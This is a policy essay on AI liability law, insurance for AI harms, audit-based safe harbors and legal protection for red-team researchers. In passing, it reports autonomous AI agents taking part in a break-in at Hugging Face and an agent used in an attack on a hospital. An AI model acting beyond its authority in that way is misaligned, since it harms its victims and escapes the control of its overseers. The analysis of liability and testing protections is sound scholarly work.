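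A developer can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may limit this defence. The defence could matter a great deal for models whose behaviour surprises even their makers. The directive's recitals also exclude information as such. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The developer would surely argue that its medicine schedule is like the horseradish column, and the patient would reply that the directive covers software that generates advice.

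Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the hospital could not, but its patients could claim for their injuries. If a defect in the model contributed to those injuries, the criminals' part in the attack would not reduce what the developer owed the patients.

Each member state has until 9 December to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved its bill a year earlier. If a country misses the deadline, victims there normally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. But national courts must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, and victims might be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

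### Why the AI Liability Directive failed

The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 that would have helped the hospital more. The AI Liability Directive covered negligence-type claims under national law, which companies can bring as well as individuals. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, once the claimant had proved that the defendant was careless, courts would also have presumed that the carelessness led to the AI system's harmful output.

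The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Opponents had argued that the new product rules and the AI Act should have time to work first. Kosma Złotowski, a member of the European Parliament who was reviewing the proposal, called it premature and unnecessary. Axel Voss, the German member who was leading Parliament's work on it, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake that would leave victims with legal uncertainty and benefit large technology companies. Consumer and digital-rights groups later asked the Commission for new liability rules.

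Waiting was reasonable for injuries to consumers, which the Product Liability Directive covers quite well. It is much harder to justify for businesses, which must rely on 27 national systems and get no special help with evidence.

### Proposals to widen liability

The AI LEAD Act would define AI systems as products throughout the United States. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025, but Congress has not passed it. Under the bill, injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue a developer in federal court over a defective design, an inadequate warning, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous product. A developer could not use its terms of service to waive a user's rights, and states could keep stronger protections.

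This would make the epilepsy patient's case much simpler, since OpenAI could no longer argue that ChatGPT is a service. It would help the hospital less. If the agent did exactly what the criminals asked, the hospital would still have to show that the design was defective because the developer should have built the agent to refuse.

A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, would have gone further by making developers strictly liable to people who were not using the AI system, if the system did something that would be a crime or civil wrong for a human. It would have applied where the user neither intended nor could reasonably have foreseen that behaviour. An attack like the one on Hugging Face is close to what the bill's drafters had in mind. The hospital's case would probably fall outside the bill, because the criminals intended the attack.

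The Future of Life Institute's template bill covers foreseeable misuse, but an ordinary hospital shutdown would fall far below its threshold for a catastrophe. Legislators could address this by letting businesses recover financial losses from AI-enabled attacks when the developer was careless. This would be a smaller change than strict liability and would cover the kind of harm that is already common.

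## Insurance for AI harms

A hospital that won damages from a developer after an AI-enabled attack could collect only if the developer had the money. The developer might not learn what it owed until years after releasing the model. With insurance, the developer pays a premium this year instead of an uncertain bill later.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion in damages. Its average loss is $10 million a year, and an insurer might charge $14 million to cover its own costs and profit. Suppose also that a precaution costing $4 million a year would halve the risk. If the insurer priced the risk accurately, the premium would halve too, saving the developer $7 million a year. A finance department will notice that saving more readily than a smaller chance of losing a lawsuit.

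This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. If it can't, the premium stays at $14 million, the insurer pays for any accident, and the developer has less reason to be careful than it would without insurance. Economists call this moral hazard. To limit it, an insurer estimates the risk, demands controls or an audit before selling a policy, bases the premium on what it finds, and raises the premium or withdraws cover after an incident.

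### Why AI is hard to insure

Insurers normally estimate risk from records of past losses, but AI claims are few and vary enormously in size. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a think-tank paper paid for by Fathom, compares the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's invented refund policy cost Air Canada with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement.

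Insurers have no loss records for AI catastrophes. If six equally risky developers went five years without a $10 billion loss, an insurer could be 95% confident only that each developer's yearly risk was below about 10%. The right premium for each could be anything from almost nothing to nearly $1 billion a year.

Waiting for more claims may not help much, because the models that caused them will be obsolete. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose using test results in place of some of the missing records, then adjusting the price for the system's safeguards and the industry that uses it. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, so the company would profit if insurers adopted this approach. The approach seems the best available, but any flaws in the tests would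 carry over into the prices.

Insurers also need risks that are mostly independent of each other. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about ten claims a year, and $200 million would cover them in all but one or two years in a thousand. If all the businesses use the same model and a single defect would cause all the losses at once, the average loss is the same, but the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments, so the second case is close to reality.

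An insurer can limit its largest loss by capping what each policy pays, but the developer or its victims then bear any loss above the cap. Trout and colleagues think that private insurers could survive AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and that anything much larger would need public money.

Adjusting premiums after an incident requires agreement on what happened, and even on what counts as an incident. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises this difficulty for AI insurance in general. Most cyber policies, for example, require an unauthorised human or malicious code that a human deployed, according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face break-in don't clearly meet either condition.

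### Insurers' exclusions

Most insurance for AI harm is unintended. Policies written before businesses used AI widely neither include nor exclude such harm, which insurers call "silent" cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that silent cover made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. Because no one has priced this cover, it does nothing to make policyholders more careful.

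Many insurers are now preparing to remove coverage for AI harms. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, made three optional AI exclusions available in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's descriptions of them.

| Form | What it removes if generative AI caused the harm |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation, under a general liability policy |
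| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury under that policy |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the cover for products and completed work |

If a small health company built the chatbot that gave the epilepsy patient his bad medicine schedule, CG 40 47 could leave the company without general liability cover for his seizure, but CG 40 48 would not affect his claim.

Some insurers have gone further than Verisk. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder might lose cover just because the complaint mentions AI. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that have filed for exclusions, and cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests. In July, Verisk confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

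Insurers do not have to use an approved exclusion, however. AIG, for example, said it had no plans to use its own. A lawyer told Jergler that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the forms until policies came up for renewal. Erin Kenneally told the trade journalist Martin Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it. She may be right, but she has a commercial interest, because her company sells risk evidence to insurers that want to cover AI.

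The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are less worried, arguing in May 2026 that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a separate market will develop, as one did for cyberattacks. CSIS replies that the cyber market took about 20 years to develop. Exclusions could help in the long run, because a business that knows it has no cover may look for some, and an insurer that sells AI cover openly has to price it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject the pending requests quickly and to require explicit AI cover from frontier developers that sell to them.

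### Specialist cover and AIUC-1

A few companies already sell insurance for AI harms. Munich Re's policy pays if an AI system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla offers up to $25 million in cover per client and AIUC up to $50 million. These limits might suit a business whose AI sales agent makes expensive mistakes, but they are far too low for a frontier developer.

AIUC's scheme is the closest existing link between an audit and an insurance policy. AIUC's founders include Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, a former chief operating officer of METR, according to Fortune (2025). To get cover, a company must have its AI agent certified against AIUC-1, a standard for safety and reliability. Third parties then retest the agent every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

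This arrangement could ease the conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's pollution audits, in which factories wanted lenient auditors. An insurer that will pay for accidents should want a strict auditor. That incentive is weaker for an agency that sells policies backed by other insurers' money, as Armilla does, because it can earn commission even on policies that lose money. AIUC also has a commercial interest in many companies passing its standard. Several years of claims would show whether certified AI agents cause less harm, but the scheme is too new to have that record.

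### What the largest developers have

According to CSIS, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. That is 0.3% of the $100 billion catastrophe in the earlier examples. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that reportedly arranged the policy, said insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover developers of frontier models. Aon earns money by finding cover, so it has little reason to exaggerate how hard that is.

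In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for a catastrophic AI incident and that insurers might lack the capacity to cover one (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). This warning fits the other evidence, although a company selling shares has legal reasons to list everything that could go wrong. Anthropic also disclosed that it had promised to compensate others for certain losses without any upper limit, and that insurance had not fully paid for the copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

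Both companies have reportedly considered a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. A captive is useful because it sets money aside for claims, but the risk stays within the group unless the captive passes some of it to outside insurers. If the captive keeps all the risk, no outside insurer has a financial reason to inspect the developer.

### Whether insurers make their clients safer

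Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers can act much like regulators, because they have to judge which safety measures are worth having. Fire insurers' support for Underwriters Laboratories is the usual example. Another example is the Closed Claims Project, which used insurers' records of malpractice claims to find out how anaesthesia was injuring patients. Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to reduce deaths sharply and lower premiums. But the anaesthetists' professional society ran the project, so it is better evidence for sharing insurers' data than for leaving safety to insurers.

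Some of the best evidence that risk-based insurance can reduce accidents comes from underground fuel tanks. When Michigan closed its state fund for leak cleanups to new claims, tank owners had to buy private insurance priced according to risk. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found in 2011 that this change reduced the frequency of leaks by more than 20%. However, insurers can look up a tank's age and construction and compare it with thousands of similar tanks, and they can't do either for a frontier model.

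Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz collected less encouraging cases in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). As *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* summarises them, insurers have failed to control moral hazard or coordinate with each other, and have underpriced policies to win business. Some have even encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. Competition explains much of this. An insurer that pays for research into safer practices can't easily stop its rivals from using the results, and one that insists on expensive precautions may lose the client to a rival that doesn't.

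Other research supports these doubts. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found in 2007 that companies insuring directors against lawsuits did almost nothing to monitor how the directors ran their businesses. Cohen and Dehejia's study of American drivers found that wider car insurance led to more deaths on the road. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that cyber insurers had competed on price instead of improving their clients' security, and may have helped finance ransomware gangs by reimbursing ransoms.

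Cyber insurance is the most worrying precedent because it also covers a fast-changing technology and deliberate attacks. CSIS argues that cyber insurers failed because they could not see inside their clients' systems, and that independent verification would fix this for AI. That is plausible, but Fathom, which funded the CSIS paper, promotes independent verification. Such verification also would not stop insurers from competing for clients by asking for less of it.

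### Proposals for compulsory cover

The developers that most need insurance have the least reason to buy it, because they can lose no more than their assets. The judgment-proof developer described earlier has $20 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. Its own expected loss is $20 million a year, but full cover would cost at least $100 million a year, so it would not choose to buy full cover.

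Several proposals would therefore make insurance compulsory. CSIS notes that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for mandatory insurance modeled on that of the nuclear industry. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* proposes requiring insurance for certain uses of AI, alongside strict liability for some harms. Weil would combine compulsory insurance with the punitive damages he proposes for near misses.

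Cristian Trout, lead author on AIUC's report, has written the most detailed case for requiring insurance. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he proposed making frontier developers strictly liable for AI catastrophes up to a limit and requiring them to insure that liability. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which AIUC did not fund, concludes that a requirement covering every kind of AI harm at low limits would achieve little, because customers and ordinary lawsuits already give developers some reason to prevent everyday failures. Trout would instead require a few major developers to buy high limits for catastrophes only, and would forbid them to rely on a pure captive, an insurer that a company owns to cover its own risks.

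He would prefer the insurer to be a mutual, owned jointly by the developers. A single insurer could not lose clients to a more lenient rival and could pay for safety research without competitors copying it. Each member would also lose money if another was careless, so members would have a reason to monitor each other.

The main drawback is the power this would give the mutual. If the law forbids a company to release a model without insurance, the only insurer decides who may release one. A mutual owned by the market leaders could quote a newcomer a price it could not afford, and because nobody can calculate the right price, it would be hard to prove that the quote was unfair. A government would have to supervise the mutual's prices and refusals, and doing so would require much of the expertise that compulsory insurance was supposed to make less necessary.

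### The nuclear model

American nuclear plants have had to carry insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The amounts in the table are as of July 2025 and come from the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants. The last column shows who would pay for an accident that did $100 billion of harm to the public.

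| Who pays | Limit | Share of a $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's private insurers | $500 million per site | $0.5 billion |
| The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, wherever the accident happens | About $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| The same owners, through a 5% surcharge | About $7.9 million per reactor | About $0.75 billion |
| Nobody, unless Congress acts | None | About $83.7 billion |

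Plant owners pay annual premiums for the $500 million of private cover, averaging about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor. They pay into the industry pool only after an accident too large for the private cover, so the pool's $15 billion has been promised but not yet collected.

The Act caps the industry's liability at the total of these layers, a little over $16 billion. Victims could not sue the plant's owner for the other $83.7 billion. CSIS describes the federal government as standing behind the industry's layers, but the NRC more cautiously says that Congress has committed only to determine whether more relief is needed. Congress could use taxpayers' money, charge the industry more, or leave victims without full compensation. The owner of a plant with one reactor would pay about $166 million, or 0.17% of the harm, which is no more than the owner of a reactor that had no part in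 the accident would pay.

The system has worked well for a small accident. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and later compensated people for lost wages. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million of private cover then available. No American accident has required money from the industry pool.

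Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, much as insurers are starting to exclude AI. But victims of a nuclear accident, unlike victims of AI harms, have another source of payment.

AI would fit the nuclear system awkwardly. A nuclear accident happens at one known site, whereas a defective model could cause thousands of losses in different industries at once. The law would have to define which of those losses counted as a single catastrophe. Large sums can depend on such wording. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether an "act of war" exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack.

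### When a cap becomes a subsidy

CSIS recommends preparing a similar system for AI, with federal money to cover losses that exceed the industry's own funds. It cites an outline by Trout and colleagues that includes about $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars.

If six developers shared a $20 billion pool equally and one of them caused the $100 billion catastrophe, each would pay about $3.3 billion, insurers would pay $500 million, and taxpayers or victims would bear the remaining $79.5 billion. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, that shortfall is a subsidy worth about $80 million a year to a developer that would otherwise have to pay for all the harm it caused.

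The cap would also change which precautions are worth buying. The earlier $30 million precaution halves the risk and saves society $50 million a year, but under the cap it would save the six developers and their insurers only about $10 million between them. Even a mutual that knew about the precaution and counted the savings to all its members would therefore reject it. For a developer with $20 billion in assets, the cap would not weaken incentives much more than the possibility of bankruptcy already does, but it would substantially weaken the incentives of a developer that could have paid the full damages.

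A federal backstop would affect developers' behaviour from the day Congress passed it, because they would take the guarantee into account. CSIS overlooks this when it says that a backstop which never pays out would cost nothing. Trout and colleagues warn that the federal backstop for terrorism insurance, created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, works as a subsidy in practice, and they cite evidence of moral hazard.

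Nobody knows how large the nuclear subsidy is. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it in 1990 at about $22 million per reactor a year under the rules then in force, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated it in 2008 at about $600,000. The estimates differ mainly because they depend on the chance of an accident that has never happened in the United States. An estimate of a similar subsidy for AI would be even less certain.

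The government could reduce the subsidy by charging developers in advance for the risk above the cap, as *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposed. It could charge less to developers that took better precautions. Michigan's experience with fuel tanks suggests that a price based on risk can change behaviour, but the government would need a way to measure the risk. Nuclear power relies on regulation instead. A plant can't operate without a licence, and NRC inspectors can require a precaution even if it would save the plant's owner nothing. If Congress copied the cap for AI without giving a regulator similar powers, developers would get the subsidy, but the public would have much less protection than it has with nuclear power.

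## When passing an audit limits liability

The cap on nuclear liability protects every licensed plant, no matter how well or badly its owner runs it. By contrast, some legislators have proposed protecting AI developers from lawsuits only if they pass an audit or publish certain safety information. What victims would lose depends on the certificate's legal effect.

### One lawsuit under four rules

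Suppose the epilepsy patient sues the chatbot's developer for negligence, claiming $2 million in losses. An auditor had certified the chatbot in March. In May, the developer's staff noticed that the chatbot was giving people dangerous schedules for stopping their medicines, but did nothing. The patient had his seizure in June, and his lawyers have found a record showing that the staff knew about the problem.

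| Legal effect of the certificate | What happens in court | What the patient collects |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of reasonable care | The jury weighs the certificate against the May record and probably finds the developer careless | $2 million |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | The court assumes the developer was careful until the patient produces the May record, and the jury then decides | $2 million |
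| Complete defence | The case ends when the developer shows that the certificate was valid in June | Nothing |
| Cap on damages, here $250,000 | The jury finds the developer careless, but the judge reduces the award | $250,000 |

The presumption changes less than its name suggests, because a patient who sues for negligence has to prove carelessness even without it. It would matter more if the law required unusually strong evidence to overcome it.

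American courts already tend to treat compliance with a standard as evidence of reasonable care, which a jury may reject. In a 1932 case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

Some laws give approval much more weight. In 2008, the US Supreme Court held that patients generally can't bring state-law claims over the design of a medical device that has passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, the Department of Homeland Security can approve anti-terrorism products, which limits the seller's liability after an attack to an amount of insurance that the department sets.

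### The clause that SB 813 lost

California's SB 813 originally offered a complete defence to developers of certified AI systems and businesses that used them. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), which analyses the March 2025 version, nobody could have recovered damages for an injury caused by a certified system unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional. The committee gives the example of a company that puts certified driving software in its cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The committee adds that companies would have a reason not to look for problems, since knowing about them could make the harm seem intentional.

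A coalition including the Children's Advocacy Institute pointed out that the defence would still apply even if the certifier had begun to withdraw the certificate and the Attorney General was removing the certifier.

Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that only developers could use. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a victim could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The patient's May record would probably have been enough. The bill stalled that year. Its sponsor, Fathom, told Axios in October that the next version would change the type of legal protection (*Bill spotlight*, 2025). In January 2026, McNerney removed the protection.

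The clause was most likely removed because it drew opposition without winning over the companies it was meant to attract. The Consumer Attorneys of California objected that courts could already take a good standard into account, and that victims should not lose their rights because of a bad one. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill even when it included the protection. After the clause was removed, TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives", according to a Senate analysis in CalMatters.

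Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, according to the text in CalMatters. Courts would have treated such an audit in much the same way without the law.

Ohio legislators are still considering House Bill 628. According to an Ohio General Assembly analysis, the bill would create a presumption "against liability" for AI that a licensed verifier has approved. That could be broader than California's presumption of care, because it might also help a developer in a product liability case, where the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. BillTrack50 lists the bill's last action as its referral to a committee in February 2026.

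### Protection without an audit

Two other bills offered developers protection without requiring an audit. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the federal *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act; U.S. Congress, 2025) in June 2025. It would make a developer immune when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used its product to serve a client and the product made an error. The developer would have to publish the instructions that shape the model's behaviour and a description of how it tested the model, and tell professionals about known weaknesses. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

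The epilepsy patient could still sue the developer under this bill, because he asked the chatbot himself. If his neurologist had used it to write the schedule, he could have sued only the neurologist. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Lummis, 2025) denies that this is blanket immunity, since professionals would keep their duty to check the output. That is fair when a competent doctor would catch the error. If a competent doctor would miss it, the neurologist was not careless, and the patient may get nothing from anyone.

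The bill's best idea is to give a developer 30 days to update its documents after it discovers a serious new weakness. A developer that missed this deadline would lose its immunity for later harm caused by the missing update. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no co-sponsors and no action after the bill's introduction.

Under Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a frontier developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm had to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. It also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the AI, without meaningful human control, that would be a crime if a human did it. To qualify for this protection, the developer had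 to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report on its tests. The developer had to state in the protocol whether it would use outside assessors, but it did not have to use them.

A careless developer whose model contributed to 99 deaths could therefore have owed the families full damages, but could have owed nothing if there had been 100 deaths. This is backwards, because a judgment-proof developer already has too little reason to prevent the largest disasters.

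Senator Bill Cunningham filed the bill in February 2026, and OpenAI testified for it. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, 2026). Gabriel Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said 90% of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability (Capitol Fax, *It’s just a bill*, 2026).

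In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor" and that the company had been silent on that provision when it backed the bill (Miller (2026), *It's just a bill*). This explanation is a little hard to accept, because the safe harbor was the bill's central provision and Cutinello, reporting on a senate hearing, called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI". After the bill missed a series of deadlines, the senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly (2026), *SB3444*). Illinois enacted the audit law, SB 315, instead.

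Some of the momentum in Congress is now toward expanding liability. In October, Representative Lori Trahan, who helped write the federal licensing draft, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

### What protection buys

Outside Illinois, a developer that volunteers for an audit pays perhaps $1 million and may get an unfavorable result. Protection from lawsuits gives it a strong reason to volunteer anyway. But if the protection saves the developer $10 million a year in damages, victims collect $10 million a year less. The public gains only if the audits prevent enough harm, or save enough in legal costs, to make up for that loss. Where the law already requires an audit, as Illinois law will from 2028, developers don't need this incentive to take part.

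Certainty is a better argument for limiting liability. A standard settles in advance what reasonable care requires, so developers need not overspend on precautions or hold back a useful product for fear of what a jury will decide. This works if the standard is good and approval is hard to get. In the medical device case, the Supreme Court noted that the Food and Drug Administration spends an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application. Frontier AI has no agreed standard for such a review, so a complete defence today would mostly protect developers from liability for harms that the certifier's chosen standard failed to address.

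Suppose a developer has met every requirement of a standard, but its chatbot still has a 2% chance each year of a failure that causes $500 million worth of injuries. The expected harm is $10 million a year. The standard doesn't mention having doctors review a sample of medical conversations, but these reviews would halve the risk, preventing $5 million of expected harm a year at an annual cost of $2 million.

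Under ordinary negligence, a court applying the Hand formula would find the developer careless for skipping the reviews. Skipping them would expose the developer to $10 million a year in expected damages, so it pays the $2 million for them. If passing the audit were a complete defence, the developer would owe nothing either way and would save $2 million by skipping the reviews. Victims would then bear $10 million a year in expected harm instead of $5 million.

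A cap has the same effect if it is low enough. With damages capped at $50 million, skipping the reviews would cost the developer an average of only $1 million a year, so it would still skip them. It would do the reviews only if the cap exceeded $100 million. A rebuttable presumption weakens the incentive much less. If victims could overcome it more than one time in five, the developer would expect to pay more than $2 million a year for skipping the reviews.

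Legislators could limit a defence to the dangers the auditor actually tested, and end it when the developer learns of a danger the auditor missed. The patient would then win, because the developer knew about the faulty schedules in May. But a developer that never looked for such dangers would keep its protection, so the defence would also have to end for dangers the developer should have found. Courts would then again have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care, and the defence would provide little of the certainty it was meant to offer.

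### When the audit becomes evidence for the victim

An audit can also increase what a developer owes. If an auditor had reported the dangerous schedules in April and the developer had ignored the warning, the report would be the patient's best evidence, because it would show that the developer knew of the danger. That knowledge might also support punitive damages. The developer's lawyers would probably advise it to ask for a narrower audit next year, or to receive the worst findings by telephone rather than in writing.

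Something similar has happened in cybersecurity. Companies often have their lawyers hire the experts who investigate a data breach, hoping that legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers out of court, will cover the report. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over such a report, because the bank would have commissioned a similar one even without the threat of lawsuits. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found in 2023 that, to preserve privilege, lawyers often told investigators not to put their recommendations in writing, which made the investigations less useful for preventing future breaches.

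Privilege is particularly ill-suited to a public audit, because a company that shares a privileged report with a regulator or an insurer may lose the privilege. Privilege also withholds evidence that the patient needs.

One alternative is to keep audits out of court, as a number of US states have done by law for companies' voluntary environmental audits. The Environmental Protection Agency objected to the secrecy and instead reduces fines for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that companies were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them, so leniency seems to work best when companies have a real chance of getting caught. The White House's AI task force has similarly urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House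 Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Lower fines don't reduce what victims can recover, as long as they can still sue.

American aviation law separates facts from conclusions. People suing over a plane crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's report on its probable cause in court, but they can use the investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI would let the patient see the test results and the May record but not the auditor's opinion that the developer had been careless. Auditors could then write frankly without their opinions deciding the lawsuit. This seems the best of the compromises, though facts and conclusions would be hard to separate in AI, because a finding that a safeguard is "inadequate" is partly fact and partly judgement.

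Compulsory audits reduce the problem further. A developer in Illinois won't be able to avoid bad findings by not hiring an auditor, and the law doesn't list fear of lawsuits as a ground for redacting a report. The auditor could still come under pressure to write less down.

### Suing the auditor

If a certificate stops a victim from suing the developer, the certifier may be the only party left to sue. The longest test of claims against certifiers involves Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved PIP's quality system. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never inspected the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010. PIP went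 bankrupt, so women sued TÜV, which replied that PIP had deceived it too.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it used the wrong silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to check such records, test products or make surprise visits, but had to act if it saw signs that a product might break the rules. The court left damages to national law, and Schmitt lost. But Germany's highest civil court accepted in 2020 that patients could in principle claim against a careless certifier, and a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

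An auditor who certifies an AI company's management system without testing its models is in much the same position as TÜV. The rulings suggest that such an auditor may avoid liability if everything looked normal, but not if it ignored a warning, such as missing log entries. They also show that victims may need a decade to find out whether the auditor is liable. The EU has since required certifiers of medical devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years, which will probably protect patients better than the lawsuits did.

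American law is also unsettled. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. Courts have been more protective of accountants. In 1931 Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to let a lender sue a careless auditor for negligence, fearing "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

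The same fear is the best argument for the immunity that the federal licensing draft would give IVOs. An auditor held responsible for a tenth of the $500 million chatbot failure would owe $50 million, or 50 times the fee for a $1 million audit. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies instead wanted auditors to face "reputational and legal consequences" for negligence, according to a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Their members would be paying for the audits, so these groups have an interest in making sure the audits are reliable.

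After the payments company Wirecard collapsed, Germany raised the cap on what a listed company's auditor owes for ordinary negligence to €16 million and removed the cap for gross negligence. A similar rule for AI evaluators, with compulsory insurance, would let small firms stay in business while leaving full liability for those that certify systems without examining them. Legislators should at least avoid giving certified developers a complete defence while also making certifiers immune, because people harmed by the AI would then have nobody to sue.

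### Protecting people who test without permission

Outside testers who have no contract with a developer face a different legal risk. To find out whether a chatbot will explain how to build a bomb, a researcher has to ask it, and most developers' terms of service forbid that. The developer could close the researcher's account or, in theory, sue under laws against hacking.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith, protect users' privacy and report flaws responsibly. Developers would also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts. A criminal can claim to be a researcher, but Longpre and colleagues answered that a court can judge good faith afterwards from what the person did, and that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers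 before they start.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, adds a system for reporting what testers find. It proposes standard report forms, programmes at each developer that accept reports of any kind of flaw, and a central body to pass reports on, because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on others. Software companies have run similar programmes for security bugs for years, but many of those exclude harms such as biased or dangerous advice, so they might not accept a report about the epilepsy patient's schedule.

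Governments have given testers some protection. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law, but companies can still sue, and it is unclear how much other AI testing counts as "security" research. In October 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against a separate exemption for AI safety researchers from the law on breaking digital locks, partly because that law was not their main obstacle. HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard promise to protect AI research in January 2026 that developers can adopt. Such a promise places little burden on developers and takes nothing from victims, so it is much easier to defend than the protections in SB 813 or SB 3444.

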